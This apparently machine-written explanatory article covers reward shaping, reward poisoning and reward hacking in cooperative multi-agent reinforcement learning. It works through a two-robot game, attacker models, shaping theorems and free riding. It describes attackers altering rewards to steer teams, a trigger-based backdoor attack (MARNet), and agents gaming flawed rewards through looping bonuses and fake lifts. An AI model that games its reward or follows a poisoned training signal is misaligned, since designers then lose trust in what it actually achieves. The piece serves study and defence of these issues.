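# Reward shaping attacks on team rewards in cooperative multi-agent learning

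## Team rewards and how they can be changed

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn together and all receive the same team reward, a number computed from their joint result. The team reward is a proxy for the intended objective, which is what the designer wants the team to achieve, and the two can differ. A designer may write a reward that encourages the wrong behavior, an outsider may alter the rewards before they reach the agents, or one member of the team may misbehave and lead the others away from the objective. "Reward shaping attack" is a loose name for the deliberate cases. The accidental ones work in much the same way, so it makes sense to study them together.

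### How a team learns from one reward

Take a single agent first. At each step it is in some state s, takes an action a, receives a reward r and arrives in a new state s′. The rule by which it chooses actions is its policy. Learning means adjusting the policy so that the rewards add up to more over time, with later rewards usually shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Q-learning, a simple and widely used method, keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a) of the total reward that follows from taking action a in state s, and corrects one entry after every step:

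Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here α is the learning rate, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in the new state. A task that ends after one step has no next state, so with α = 0.1 an entry of 0 moves to 1 after a reward of 10 and to −0.5 after a reward of −5. The designer's goals enter the formula only through r, so changing r changes the learned values even though the update rule stays the same.

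The usual model of the cooperative case is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP, which Amato (2024) sets out in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. At each step, all agents act simultaneously, and their actions form the joint action. The state and the joint action determine the team reward, which is a single number, and the probabilities of the next state. Each agent then gets its own observation, which may show only part of the state, and chooses its next action based on its history of observations and actions. The agents' individual policies together form the joint policy. The best joint policy has the highest expected total team reward.

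Because all agents receive the same reward, none can tell from it how much its own action contributed to the result. This is the credit assignment problem. The shared reward also ties each agent's learning to its teammates' behaviour. Amato explains that if every agent runs Q-learning on its own, each learns the value of its actions given what the others did during training, while the others are also changing. He knows of no method that learns directly from experience and is guaranteed to find the best joint policy in a Dec-POMDP. Teams therefore commonly fall short of their best performance even without an attacker.

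Most cooperative systems use centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, the learning program can use any available information, including the true state and the other agents' policies. After training, each agent acts only on its own observations. The alternatives are to centralise both training and execution, which becomes unmanageable as the number of joint actions grows, or to let each agent learn separately from the start.

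Learning can also be online or offline. In online learning, the agents act, observe the reward and update as they go. In offline learning, they learn from a fixed dataset of past episodes. An offline attacker can therefore edit the whole dataset before learning begins, while an online attacker has to decide on each change as the reward arrives.

The same model covers teams of language models. Amato describes work from 2026 in which an agent's observation is its prompt, its action is the complete response it writes, and all the agents share one reward. That reward comes from the grader, the program or model that scores the team's work, so what the agents learn depends on the grader's scores.

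### Two robots and a crate

A small game makes the difficulties easy to calculate. Two robots stand at either end of a crate, and each must lift or wait without knowing what the other will do. The team reward depends on both choices:

| | Robot 2 lifts | Robot 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 lifts | 10 | −5 |
| Robot 1 waits | −5 | 2 |

A Nash equilibrium is a joint policy from which no agent gains by changing its own behaviour alone. "Both lift" is a Nash equilibrium because a robot that switches to waiting lowers the team reward from 10 to −5. "Both wait" is also one, because a robot that switches to lifting lowers the reward from 2 to −5. The robots would have to switch together to get from 2 to 10. Neither robot has a dominant strategy, a choice that is best whatever the other does, because each does best by matching the other.

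Which equilibrium the team reaches depends on where it starts. Suppose robot 1 lifts with probability p and robot 2 with probability q. Weighting the four cells by their probabilities gives an expected team reward of

22pq − 7p − 7q + 2

Robot 1 controls p, and each small increase in p changes the expected reward at the rate 22q − 7. That rate is positive when q is above 7/22, about 0.32, and negative below it. If both robots start by lifting 35% of the time, the rate is +0.7, and learners that follow the slope lift more and more often until both always lift. If both start at 30%, the rate is −0.4, and they lift less and less often until both always wait. There is a third equilibrium at exactly 7/22 each, with an expected reward of about −0.23, but a small change in either robot's probability moves the team away from it. Nobody has tampered with the reward in this example.

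If both robots start by choosing between lifting and waiting with equal probability, lifting earns 2.5 on average and waiting earns −1.5, so they learn to lift. Coordination is harder in some other games. In the Climb Game, an example in *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018), each of two agents picks A, B or C. The best outcome is for both to pick A, but A does badly with a partner who picks at random. Agents that learn separately therefore move towards C first, then switch to B as they try alternatives. They stop there because both playing B is an equilibrium, though a worse one than both playing A. This problem is called relative overgeneralisation. An action looks good because it does tolerably whatever the partner does, so agents choose it over the action that does best with the right partner. The two-robot game avoids this problem because the team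 receives the same penalty when one robot waits beside a lifting partner as when one lifts alone.

A large enough penalty for failure can also discourage agents from trying. *Potentially Optimal Joint Actions Recognition for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a predator-prey task in which an agent that tries to capture the prey alone fails and is penalized. As the penalty grows, agents tend to avoid trying at all, so they miss the large reward for capturing the prey together.

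Games of this kind descend from the Stag Hunt, in which two players each choose between a risky joint hunt and a safe solo one. *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (2017) describes how learners can drift toward the poorer equilibrium as their partners become less and less likely to join the hunt. Caution can be useful in the Stag Hunt because, unlike in the crate game, each player has a separate payoff and the safe choice really is safe. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) tests this on a 9 × 9 grid where two agents earn 4 each for catching a stag together and 2 each if both settle for hare, while an agent that goes for the stag alone gets 0. When the agents trained together, a risk-aversion parameter determined which equilibrium they reached, and the more risk-averse agents settled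 on hare and earned less. When the experimenters then added noise to a partner's behaviour, those agents kept most of their reward, while the less risk-averse agents lost much of theirs. If a designer finds a team in the "worse" equilibrium, the cause may be bad luck or caution built into the learning method rather than tampering.

### Three routes to an unintended outcome

The designer's own reward can be flawed. Suppose the 10 points for a joint lift depend on sensors in the robots' arms and not on the position of the crate. The robots can then earn the 10 points by raising their arms without gripping anything, while the crate stays on the floor. This is reward hacking, which means earning high reward without achieving the intended objective. A shaping term can also be flawed. This is an extra reward added to the task reward to guide or speed up learning, such as a point for each robot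 that touches the handle. One form, potential-based shaping, is proven not to change a team's Nash equilibria, but designers can add bonuses of any form. Amato warns that extra rewards meant to encourage exploration can bias learning and leave a team worse off than without them.

In reward poisoning, an outsider alters a reward that the designer wrote correctly. Suppose the attacker intercepts the score for a joint lift and replaces 10 with 1, leaving the other rewards unchanged. "Both lift" is still an equilibrium, because 1 is better than −5. But the tipping point has changed, because the expected reward now rises with p at a rate of 13q − 7, which is positive only when the partner lifts more than about 54% of the time. Robots that start out equally likely to lift or wait used to learn to lift, but now they learn to wait, because lifting averages −2 and waiting averages −1.5.

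The rewards may also be accurate while one team member is corrupt. If robot 2 always waits, the best robot 1 can do is wait too, and the team earns 2. Robot 2 can do more damage by acting unpredictably. If it lifts at random with probability 7/22, the team averages about −0.23 whatever robot 1 does. A defence that checks the rewards for tampering would not detect either attack, because the rewards are unaltered. Wu, McMahan and colleagues (2023) make the same distinction in *Reward-Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They contrast their attacker, who is not one of the learners and can poison all the learners' rewards at once, with earlier work in which the attacker controls a learner.

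### What an attacker knows, changes and wants

Attackers in the literature have very different powers, so saying that an attack succeeded means little unless the reader knows what the attacker could do.

The most generous assumption is that the attacker has full knowledge, which is called the white-box setting. In *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Liu and Lai (2023) give this attacker all of the environment's rewards and transition probabilities. Their gray-box attacker does not know the environment or the agents' learning algorithm, but knows which joint policy it wants them to learn. Their black-box attacker does not know a target policy either, and has only its own reward function, which it wants the agents to maximise unknowingly.

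Other papers make different assumptions about the attacker's knowledge and the learners' behavior. The attacker in *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (2020) knows the environment but not the learner's algorithm. The attacker in *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) starts out knowing nothing about rewards or transitions and relies only on the learners being reasonably competent. Wu and colleagues let their attacker read the whole dataset but assume only that the learners will avoid an action if another one is better in every case. This makes dominant strategies very useful to an attacker, because once the poisoned data make an action dominant, the details of the learning algorithm hardly matter.

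An attacker needs some point of access to the rewards. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of training on an untrusted simulator whose reward channel someone can tamper with. Stored datasets and user feedback that serves as the reward are other points of access. In a team, it also matters where the attacker intervenes. Someone who alters the output of a shared grader changes the reward for every agent alike. Liu and Lai, as well as Wu and colleagues, study a more powerful attacker. They work with Markov games, where each agent has its own reward and a team reward is the special case in which all of these are equal. Their attacker can send different rewards to different agents, so a team that began with a common reward may end up learning from conflicting ones.

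Most of these attackers have a target policy, the joint policy that they want the team to learn. In the crate game it might be "both wait". Others simply want the team to do badly. In the single-agent setting of *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the attacker has a limited budget, knows only which states and actions exist, and tries to make even the best policy that the agent learns under attack perform as poorly as possible. The two aims can lead to different outcomes. The lowest score in the crate game is −5, when exactly one robot lifts. This is not an equilibrium under the true rewards, so an attacker who wants it must keep the robots from learning what they would otherwise learn from those rewards. Liu and Lai fit both aims into one framework by letting the attacker choose its own reward function. To harm one agent, for instance, the attacker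 can use 1 minus that agent's reward.

The attack cost is the total size of the changes that the attacker makes to the rewards. The most common measure is the sum of the absolute differences between true and altered rewards, |r − r̃|, over every step. Wu and colleagues use this measure for a recorded dataset, and Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues use it for online learning by a single agent. Liu and Lai also sum over the agents and add one unit for every action that the attacker overrides.

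Such choices affect the totals a good deal. If an attacker cuts the reward for a joint lift from 10 to 1 in 100 recorded episodes, the attack cost is 900 when the dataset stores the team reward once, and 1,800 when it counts each of two robots' copies separately. *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) instead uses the Euclidean distance between the true and poisoned reward functions, so changes of 3 and 4 to two entries give 5 rather than their sum, 7. An attacker who minimises that distance has reason to spread many small changes across entries, while one who minimises the plain sum would be indifferent. *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* adds a fixed penalty for each step on which a learner departs from the target policy, so a single number combines the cost of the attack with a penalty for its failure. Attack costs from different papers are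 therefore seldom directly comparable.

Researchers mostly judge online attacks by how fast departures from the target policy and the attacker's cost grow during training. Liu and Lai call an attack successful if the number of departures grows more slowly than the number of steps, so that departures become a vanishing fraction of the agents' actions. They call a successful attack efficient if its cost also grows more slowly than the number of steps. Some environments resist efficient attacks because of their structure. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues prove, for one agent in a class of environments with linear structure, that the cost of forcing certain target policies grows as fast as the length of training, even when the learner has no special defences.

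### What the name covers

"Reward shaping attack" is not an established term. Most of the relevant research is called "reward poisoning" when there is an attacker and "reward hacking" when learners exploit a flaw in the reward they were given. The word "shaping" still fits, because designers and attackers can both change a reward by adding to it. A designer who shapes a reward replaces r with r plus a bonus. The attacker in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2020) replaces r with r + δ, choosing δ to drive the agent to a target policy. The paper makes this connection too, noting that a teacher could use the same techniques to help the learner.

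Many attacks on learning agents leave the reward alone and so fall outside this subject. *Optimal Cost Constrained Adversarial Attacks For Multiple Agent Systems* (2023) lists five kinds of attack, which alter the agent's observations, its environment, its actions, its rewards, or a mixture of these. The survey by Wu, Wang and colleagues, *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), reports that most published attacks target what the agent perceives and comparatively few target its rewards or actions. Attacks on perception often come after training, when they can make a team act badly without changing what it has learned. For example, *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds small disturbances to the observations of a trained team. Standen, Kim and Szabo survey the literature on attacks at that stage in *SoK* (2023).

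Attacks that change only actions are a borderline case. *Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an attacker that swaps the agent's action for another before it reaches the environment. The reward is genuine, but the agent credits it to the action it chose rather than the one that took effect, and so learns something false. Such attacks are relevant here only when combined with changes to the reward. MARNet, an attack on cooperative teams described in the 2025 survey, lets an outsider corrupt team members by tampering with both actions and rewards to plant a hidden trigger. The team behaves normally until the trigger appears in the environment, and then the agents that observe it take the worst actions available to them.

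## Bonuses that change what a team learns to do

Designers add shaping terms because the task reward often comes too rarely for agents to learn much from it. A robot soccer team rewarded only for scoring may play for a long time without learning which passes helped. A bonus for intermediate steps gives the team more frequent feedback. But the agents then maximise the sum of the task reward and the bonus, and doing the task may no longer earn the highest total.

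### Paying the robots to wait

Suppose the designer of the crate game wants to spare the robots' motors and adds a bonus of c to the team reward for each robot that waits. The table becomes:

| | Robot 2 lifts | Robot 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 lifts | 10 | −5 + c |
| Robot 1 waits | −5 + c | 2 + 2c |

"Both wait" pays more than "both lift" once 2 + 2c exceeds 10, which happens when c exceeds 4. "Both lift" remains an equilibrium until c exceeds 15, because a robot that switches to waiting on its own changes the team reward from 10 to −5 + c. When c is between 4 and 15, both outcomes are equilibria, but their ranking is reversed. Above 15, waiting is a dominant strategy.

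With c = 5, two waiting robots score 12 and two lifting robots score 10. A designer who watches only the total would think the waiting team does better than one that lifts the crate every time.

Smaller bonuses can do harm too. If robot 2 lifts with probability q, robot 1 gains from lifting more often only when 22q − 7 − c is positive, so the tipping point moves from 7/22 to (7 + c)/22. A bonus of 1 raises it from about 32% to about 36%. Robots that start by lifting 35% of the time would learn to lift without this bonus, but with it they learn to wait, even though the team reward is still 10 when both lift and only 4 when both wait. Robots that start out equally likely to lift or wait learn to wait only when c exceeds 4. The largest safe bonus therefore depends on how often the robots lift at the start, as well as on the reward table, which matters for the capping rule in "Designing and testing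 a team reward".

### Bonuses that a team can collect forever

In a one-step game each robot can collect the bonus only once, but in longer tasks agents can collect it repeatedly. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) describes an early case from robot soccer, in which a player rewarded for touching the ball learned to touch it over and over instead of playing. In another early case, a program learning to ride a bicycle was rewarded for progress towards a goal and learned to ride in a loop, collecting those rewards indefinitely.

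Extending the crate task beyond one step shows how this works. The robots start with their hands off the crate. They can take hold, keep hold or let go, and while holding the crate they can lift it, which earns a reward of 10 and ends the episode. The designer adds a bonus of 1 each time they take hold. With a discount factor of 0.99, taking hold and then lifting earns a discounted total of 1 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.9. Repeatedly taking hold and letting go earns 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, for a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.99²), or about 50, so the robots do best if they never lift the crate.

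With a discount factor of 0.9, the loop is worth about 5.3 and lifting is worth 10, so the same bonus is harmless. A bonus that is harmless in tests at one discount factor can therefore be harmful at another.

### Potential-based shaping

The remedy is to charge the agents for leaving a good state as much as they earned by reaching it. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is higher for states that look closer to success. The shaping term for a step from s to s′ is

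F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the learner's own discount factor. Let the potential be 1 when the robots have hold of the crate and 0 when they do not. With γ = 0.99, taking hold earns 0.99 and letting go earns −1. The −1 comes one step later, so it counts as −0.99, and the round trip earns exactly nothing.

The same cancellation happens along any path. Over the states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, the discounted shaping terms add up to

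[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

Each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so only the first and last terms remain. If the task never ends and the potentials are bounded, the last term, γⁿΦ(sₙ), shrinks to zero. If the episode ends, the designer sets the potential of the final state to zero. Either way, the shaping adds −Φ(s₀) in total, whatever the agents do. Completing a loop from a state with non-zero potential may produce a small gain or loss, but the rest of the path cancels it.

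Every joint policy therefore gains or loses the same amount from a given starting state, so the ranking of joint policies does not change. In the one-step crate game, a potential-based term adds the same number to all four cells, so unlike the waiting bonus, it cannot make "both wait" earn a higher reward than "both lift".

Ng and colleagues proved that, for a single agent, adding a term of this form preserves the optimal policy. They also proved that any other added reward can lead to a suboptimal policy unless the designer knows more about the environment.

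*Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) extends the single-agent result to several learners. It shows that potential-based shaping does not change the set of Nash equilibria, however many agents receive it. If all agents but one keep their policies fixed, the remaining agent faces a single-agent problem, and the shaping does not change its best responses.

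Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, proved that potential-based shaping is both sufficient and necessary to guarantee unchanged equilibria in games where each player may have its own reward and its own potential. To prove sufficiency, they start with the inequality that defines an equilibrium, in which a player's expected total reward is at least as high as it would be under any other policy of its own. They subtract the player's potential Φᵢ(s) from both sides, which keeps the inequality true, and show that the result is the equilibrium condition for the shaped game.

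The proof that the potential-based form is necessary uses a game in which a bonus of any other form does damage. Player 1 can go from state 1 to state 3 directly or through state 2, and the other players have no influence. Suppose a bonus pays 1 for the step from state 1 to state 2 and nothing elsewhere, which no choice of potentials can reproduce. If the direct route carries a task reward of 0.5 and the detour carries none, the player should go directly. With the bonus, the detour earns 1, so the player takes it. This proves that every bonus outside the potential-based form fails in some game, not that it fails in the designer's game. Plenty of ad hoc bonuses work, but without a guarantee.

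### What the theorems leave open

A team game can have several equilibria, and shaping can change which one the team learns. Wiewiora showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a single agent with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped agent whose Q-values start at the potentials. Devlin and Kudenko proved the same for each agent in a group, provided that the agents choose actions by the relative size of their Q-values, not the absolute size. By changing where learning starts, shaping changes what an agent tries early on and therefore what its teammates experience, so the group may settle in a different equilibrium of the original game. In two earlier applications that Devlin and Kudenko review, the shaped teams were more likely to reach a better equilibrium, but a badly chosen potential could just as well push a team towards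 a worse one.

Designers deliberately use bonuses to influence what a team learns to do. *An Empirical Study of Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Advice* tested three shaping schemes in KeepAway, a simulated soccer exercise in which one side tries to keep the ball. The schemes encouraged behaviour such as keeping a minimum distance from teammates and taking on specific roles.

Training may also end before the agent unlearns a misleading potential. Suppose a potential of 100 makes a worthless final action look valuable. In the equivalent unshaped learner, that action's Q-value starts at 100, although its correct value is 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, each update removes a tenth of the error, so the agent has to try the action 22 times before the value drops below 10. In a large task, the agent may never try it that often.

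The shaping term and the learner must also use the same discount factor. If the shaping term uses γ′ and the learner uses a smaller γ, the potentials no longer cancel, and each visit to a state s leaves a remainder of (γ′ − γ)Φ(s). In the longer crate task, suppose γ′ = 1, γ = 0.95, and the robots have a potential of P while they hold the crate. Taking hold earns P and keeping hold adds nothing, so holding forever is worth P. Taking hold and then lifting is worth P + 0.95(10 − P). Once P exceeds 10, the robots do better to hold the crate forever than to lift it, whereas holding forever would be worth nothing if the discount factors matched.

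A non-zero potential at the end of an episode causes a similar error, because γⁿΦ(sₙ) stays in the total. In the one-step game with γ = 1, a potential of 9 on the outcome where both robots wait raises its reward from 2 to 11, above the 10 for lifting together. Lu and colleagues prevent this by requiring every terminal state to have zero potential. A time limit can break that requirement unnoticed if it stops the robots while they are holding the crate and the program leaves their potential at P.

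Potentials can change during training without breaking the guarantee, but they need some care. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, let the potential depend on time and write the shaping term as γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t), where t and t′ are the times at which the agent arrived in each state. The sum then cancels as before. The program must subtract the potential that the agent received on arrival, even if that state's potential has since changed. Suppose the robots take hold when that state's potential is 1, and the program lowers it to 0.5 before they let go. If the program then subtracts 0.5, the robots keep part of the bonus and may again gain reward by repeating the loop. With the correct rule, the potential does not have to converge, although shaping is no longer equivalent to choosing the initial Q-values.

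### Shaped rewards in a simulated factory

In *SAT-MARL*, Ritz, Phan and colleagues (2020) tried to write a full industrial specification into a team's reward. Up to eight agents carry items through a 5 × 5 grid of machines, and each item needs four processing steps before it goes to the exit. The agents have 50 time steps per episode and train for 5,000 episodes.

A reward of 5 per finished item, minus 0.1 per time step, was too sparse for the agents to learn from. Replacing the 5 with a reward of 1 per processing step solved that problem, but the agents kept using the wrong machines, trying to leave the marked paths and bumping into each other. The experimenters added penalties of 0.2 for wrong machine use, 0.1 for a path violation and 0.4 for a collision. The combined penalties reduced violations with both four and eight agents, but slowed the work only with eight.

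In a harder test, agents had to freeze during an emergency signal or take a penalty of 1. Six agents that trained with all the penalties from the start obeyed the signal but failed to finish their work within 50 steps. When the experimenters held back some of the penalties until about halfway through training, the agents learned to do both. In the eight-agent experiments, however, introducing penalties gradually worked well for agents that learned separately from individual rewards but disrupted both methods that used a shared reward. Some language-model teams train with the opposite schedule, a bonus that fades out, as described in "Shared rewards for teams of language models".

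SAT-MARL rewarded its factory agents with differences in potential, but the equilibrium theorems give its results little support. The potential was a weighted count of finished tasks, time steps and violations, and there was no separate task reward. In most experiments the shaping used a discount factor of 1 while the learners used 0.95. Ritz and colleagues matched the two factors in the emergency experiment, gave the end state zero potential, and concluded from the results that the mismatch hardly matters in practice. But if potential differences are the only reward and they cancel over an episode, every joint policy earns the same total. There is then no task reward for the theorem to preserve, and the agents' success must have come from something the theorem does not cover, such as imperfect learning in a limited number of episodes. SAT-MARL is therefore better evidence about hand-weighted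 penalties than about potential-based shaping.

### Letting a program write the bonus

Recent systems generate the shaping signal automatically. *ARMS* (Abboud and Gal, 2026) trains a neural network to turn a rare reward into a frequent one. The agents first practise on the network's current rewards. The program then checks which of two recorded path segments earned more of the original reward, repeats this for many pairs, and adjusts the network so that its total rewards for the segments rank each pair in the same order. The two phases alternate throughout training, and the learned reward replaces the original completely.

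Abboud and Gal prove that, in an environment without randomness, the Nash equilibria stay the same if, for each agent and any fixed policies of the others, the new reward ranks all paths exactly as the old one did. Even then, preserving the order of outcomes protects less than potential-based shaping does. In the crate game, cutting the reward for a joint lift from 10 to 3 preserves the order of outcomes, and "both lift" is still the best equilibrium. But the tipping point rises from 32% to about 47%, so robots that start by lifting 40% of the time now learn to wait. A trained network also matches the order only approximately. In the main experiments it compared 16-step segments while the original reward arrived every 20 steps, so some segments contained no reward to compare.

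The experiments used a pathfinding task on a 20 × 20 map, where each agent gets a new goal whenever it reaches the last one. Agents earned an underlying reward of 0.01 for each waypoint they reached on their routes. With 16 independently learning agents, this reward had reached 2,156 under ARMS by the end of training, compared with 1,307 under potential-based shaping by distance and 1,213 without shaping. The advantage was similar with 8 and 32 agents.

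Yet the 16 agents trained with ARMS reached only about 0.002 goals per time step, or half a goal for the whole team in a 256-step episode. They had learned to step back and forth, collecting the waypoint reward about half the time. This loop resembled the one in the soccer case, but here it earned the original reward, whose ranking ARMS had learned to reproduce. When Abboud and Gal made the agents explore much more during training, the rate rose to 0.031 with 16 agents, about eight goals per episode, and from 0.010 to 0.118 with 32. Abboud and Gal give goal rates only for ARMS, so it is unclear whether the teams that collected less reward reached more goals.

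On 50 new maps, the more exploratory ARMS teams also collided less. With 32 agents, they averaged 4.3 collisions per time step, compared with 6.6 for potential-based shaping and 7.8 without shaping. That may reflect better coordination, though agents that stay in one area would also collide less.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *MARS-RA*, keep the task reward and use automatic judgements to set a potential. During training, a model that handles both images and text compares the camera views of two robots to judge which is contributing more to the team. It makes each comparison in both orders to offset any preference for the first or second image. A statistical model turns the comparisons into scores, which the program scales into shares that add up to 1. Each robot's share is its potential, except at the end of the episode, when the potential is zero.

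The experiments covered three simulated tasks in which the robots otherwise earn only 1 for success and −1 for a collision or running out of time. Two robots pass through a narrow gate, three herd sheep into another room, or four collect balls. Wang and colleagues multiplied the shaping term by different weights and measured how often the trained teams succeeded:

| Shaping weight | Pass gate | Herd sheep | Collect balls |
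|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 6% | 3% |
| 0.03 | 35% | 52% | 33% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 66% | 44% |
| 0.5 | 53% | 66% | 47% |
| 1 | 52% | 68% | 46% |
| 5 | 40% | 51% | 39% |

The theorems imply that none of these weights changes the equilibria, because a potential multiplied by a constant is still a potential. Yet changing the weight took teams from almost always failing to succeeding about half the time or more. Too strong a signal also hurt performance. For a team with a fixed training budget, how well the potential guides learning can matter more than whether it preserves the equilibria.

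More accurate judges led to more successful teams. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which produced the results in the table, agreed with a detailed measure of each robot's progress in 70% of comparisons, while the smallest model tested agreed in 43%. When the judge scored each robot directly instead of comparing pairs, performance swung widely during training and ended lower, even though those scores also entered the reward through a potential. Wang and colleagues also trained two robots on a simulated copy of a real room and then tested them in the room itself, where they passed through the gate without colliding in 16 of 25 attempts.

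Because the shares add up to 1, one robot's share can rise only if another's falls. With a discount factor of 0.99, the robots' unweighted shaping terms sum to −0.01 at each step before the last. The method adds almost nothing to the team's combined reward and mainly moves reward between robots according to who seems to be contributing.

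## Free riding and the division of credit

MARS-RA moved reward towards the robot that seemed to be doing more. A plain team reward makes no such adjustment, so an agent can free ride, contributing little while receiving the same reward as the others. Idling may be the agent's best choice because it would lose more reward through effort than it would gain. An agent may also free ride because it never learns how to contribute, even though it would gain from doing so. These two problems need different remedies.

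### When effort has a private cost

*Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) analyses the incentive problem for people who share what they produce. In the basic model, nobody can observe how hard the others work, so pay can depend only on total output, while each member bears the burden of their own effort.

Suppose four agents produce an output equal to the sum of their efforts, and an effort of a costs the agent a²/2. Effort adds 1 to output per unit and has a marginal cost of a, so output minus total cost is highest when each agent's effort is 1. The team then produces 4 at a total cost of 2. If the agents split the output equally, each receives only a quarter of what its own effort adds. Each agent therefore chooses an effort of 0.25, which maximises a/4 − a²/2, and output falls from 4 to 1.

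An effort of 0.25 is a dominant strategy here, because what one agent adds to the team reward does not depend on the others' effort. If all four agents choose it, each nets about 0.22, compared with 0.5 if they all worked at 1. But when the other three work at 1, an agent can net 0.78 by dropping to 0.25.

Dividing the output differently does not help, because Holmstrom's theorem shows that no rule that always pays out exactly the whole output can make the efficient efforts a Nash equilibrium. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) fills in the details of the proof. Suppose four agents each work at effort level 1, and output then drops by a small amount ε. Whoever caused the drop saved almost ε in effort, so deterring that agent requires a pay cut of about ε. Nobody knows who it was, so all four must lose that much, or about 4ε in total. But output fell by only ε and the team must pay out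 everything that is left, so total pay can fall by only ε.

The remedy is to withhold some of the output. Suppose each agent gets 0.9 if output reaches 4, and nothing otherwise. Working then nets 0.4 and slacking nets at most 0, so full effort is an equilibrium, although 0.4 of the output is not paid out. Zero effort by everyone is also an equilibrium, because a lone worker would have to put in 4, at a cost of 8, to earn 0.9. Holmstrom concluded that firms whose owners are partly separate from their workers have an advantage over partnerships, since someone has to administer a scheme that does not pay everything out. *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) shows that this remedy does not generally work when agents dislike risk.

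Most cooperative learning systems avoid free riding because software can give every agent the full reward. If each of the four agents receives the full output rather than a quarter of it, each maximises total output minus its own cost and chooses an effort of 1. Free riding returns when a designer divides the reward among the agents and also subtracts a penalty from each agent's share for its own energy or computing time. Dividing the reward without this penalty does not cause free riding, because the same actions maximise both the whole team reward and a quarter of it.

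### Lazy agents

Agents can free ride even when each receives the full team reward and no individual penalties. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) describes the "lazy agent", which stops contributing because a teammate learned faster. Its example is a two-player soccer team rewarded for goals. Once one player shoots better than the other, the weaker player's shots tend to lower the team's score, so the weaker player learns not to shoot.

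Suppose the better player scores on 60% of shots and the other on 20%. Each shot the weaker player takes in place of the better one then loses the team 0.4 goals on average. The weaker player therefore stops shooting, although with practice it might have reached 70%. The team is stuck, like the two robots when both wait. Giving the weaker player more of the same reward would change nothing.

Teammates also make the reward hard to interpret. An agent may receive a high reward because of something a teammate did out of its sight, and credit its own last action. *Agent-Temporal Credit Assignment for Optimal Policy Preservation in Sparse Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kapoor, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) splits an agent's advantage (how much better an action turned out than expected) into a part due to the agent and a part due to its teammates. The teammates' part acts as noise in the agent's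 updates.

The noise in the team reward grows with the number of teammates. Suppose the reward is a sum to which each agent adds 1 or −1, and all the teammates choose at random. An agent's two actions then differ by 2 in their effect on the reward. To estimate that difference with a standard error of 1, the agent needs 2 trials of each action if it has one teammate, and 200 if it has a hundred. The split assumes that the team reward is a sum of individual contributions, however, which is not true in the crate game, where neither robot's lifting contributes a separate 5 points.

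### Difference rewards

A difference reward is the team reward minus what it would have been had one agent taken a default action. With waiting as the default, the crate game gives:

| | Team reward | Robot 1's difference reward | Robot 2's difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both lift | 10 | 10 − (−5) = 15 | 10 − (−5) = 15 |
| Only robot 1 lifts | −5 | −5 − 2 = −7 | 0 |
| Both wait | 2 | 0 | 0 |

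A robot that waits always gets a difference reward of 0, because replacing its action with waiting changes nothing. If a third robot waited while these two lifted the crate, it would get 10 under the team reward and 0 under the difference reward.

The subtracted term depends on the other agents' actions but not on the agent's own, so when one agent changes its action, its difference reward and the team reward change by the same amount. When robot 1 switches from waiting to lifting, both rewards rise by 15 if robot 2 lifts and fall by 7 if robot 2 waits. Robot 1's expected gain from lifting is 15q − 7(1 − q) = 22q − 7, the same as in the original game, so "both wait" remains an equilibrium and the tipping point is still 7/22. Difference rewards measure the effect of each robot's own choice, but they do not get the two robots to switch together.

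The two rewards of 15 add up to 30, three times what the team earned. Holmstrom's theorem does not apply to them because they are not shares of the team's earnings.

David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer, who developed difference rewards, set two requirements for any reward given to a single agent. Alignment means that when an agent changes its action alone, its reward rises only if the team objective also rises. Learnability means that the reward depends mainly on the agent's own action. The team reward is perfectly aligned, but it is hard to learn from in a large team because it depends on everyone's actions. An agent could easily learn from a bonus for moving its arms, but that bonus would be badly aligned with the team objective.

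In a one-step game, difference rewards are always aligned with the team reward, but not necessarily with the intended objective. If the faulty arm sensors report a joint lift while the crate stays on the floor, each robot still gets its reward of 15.

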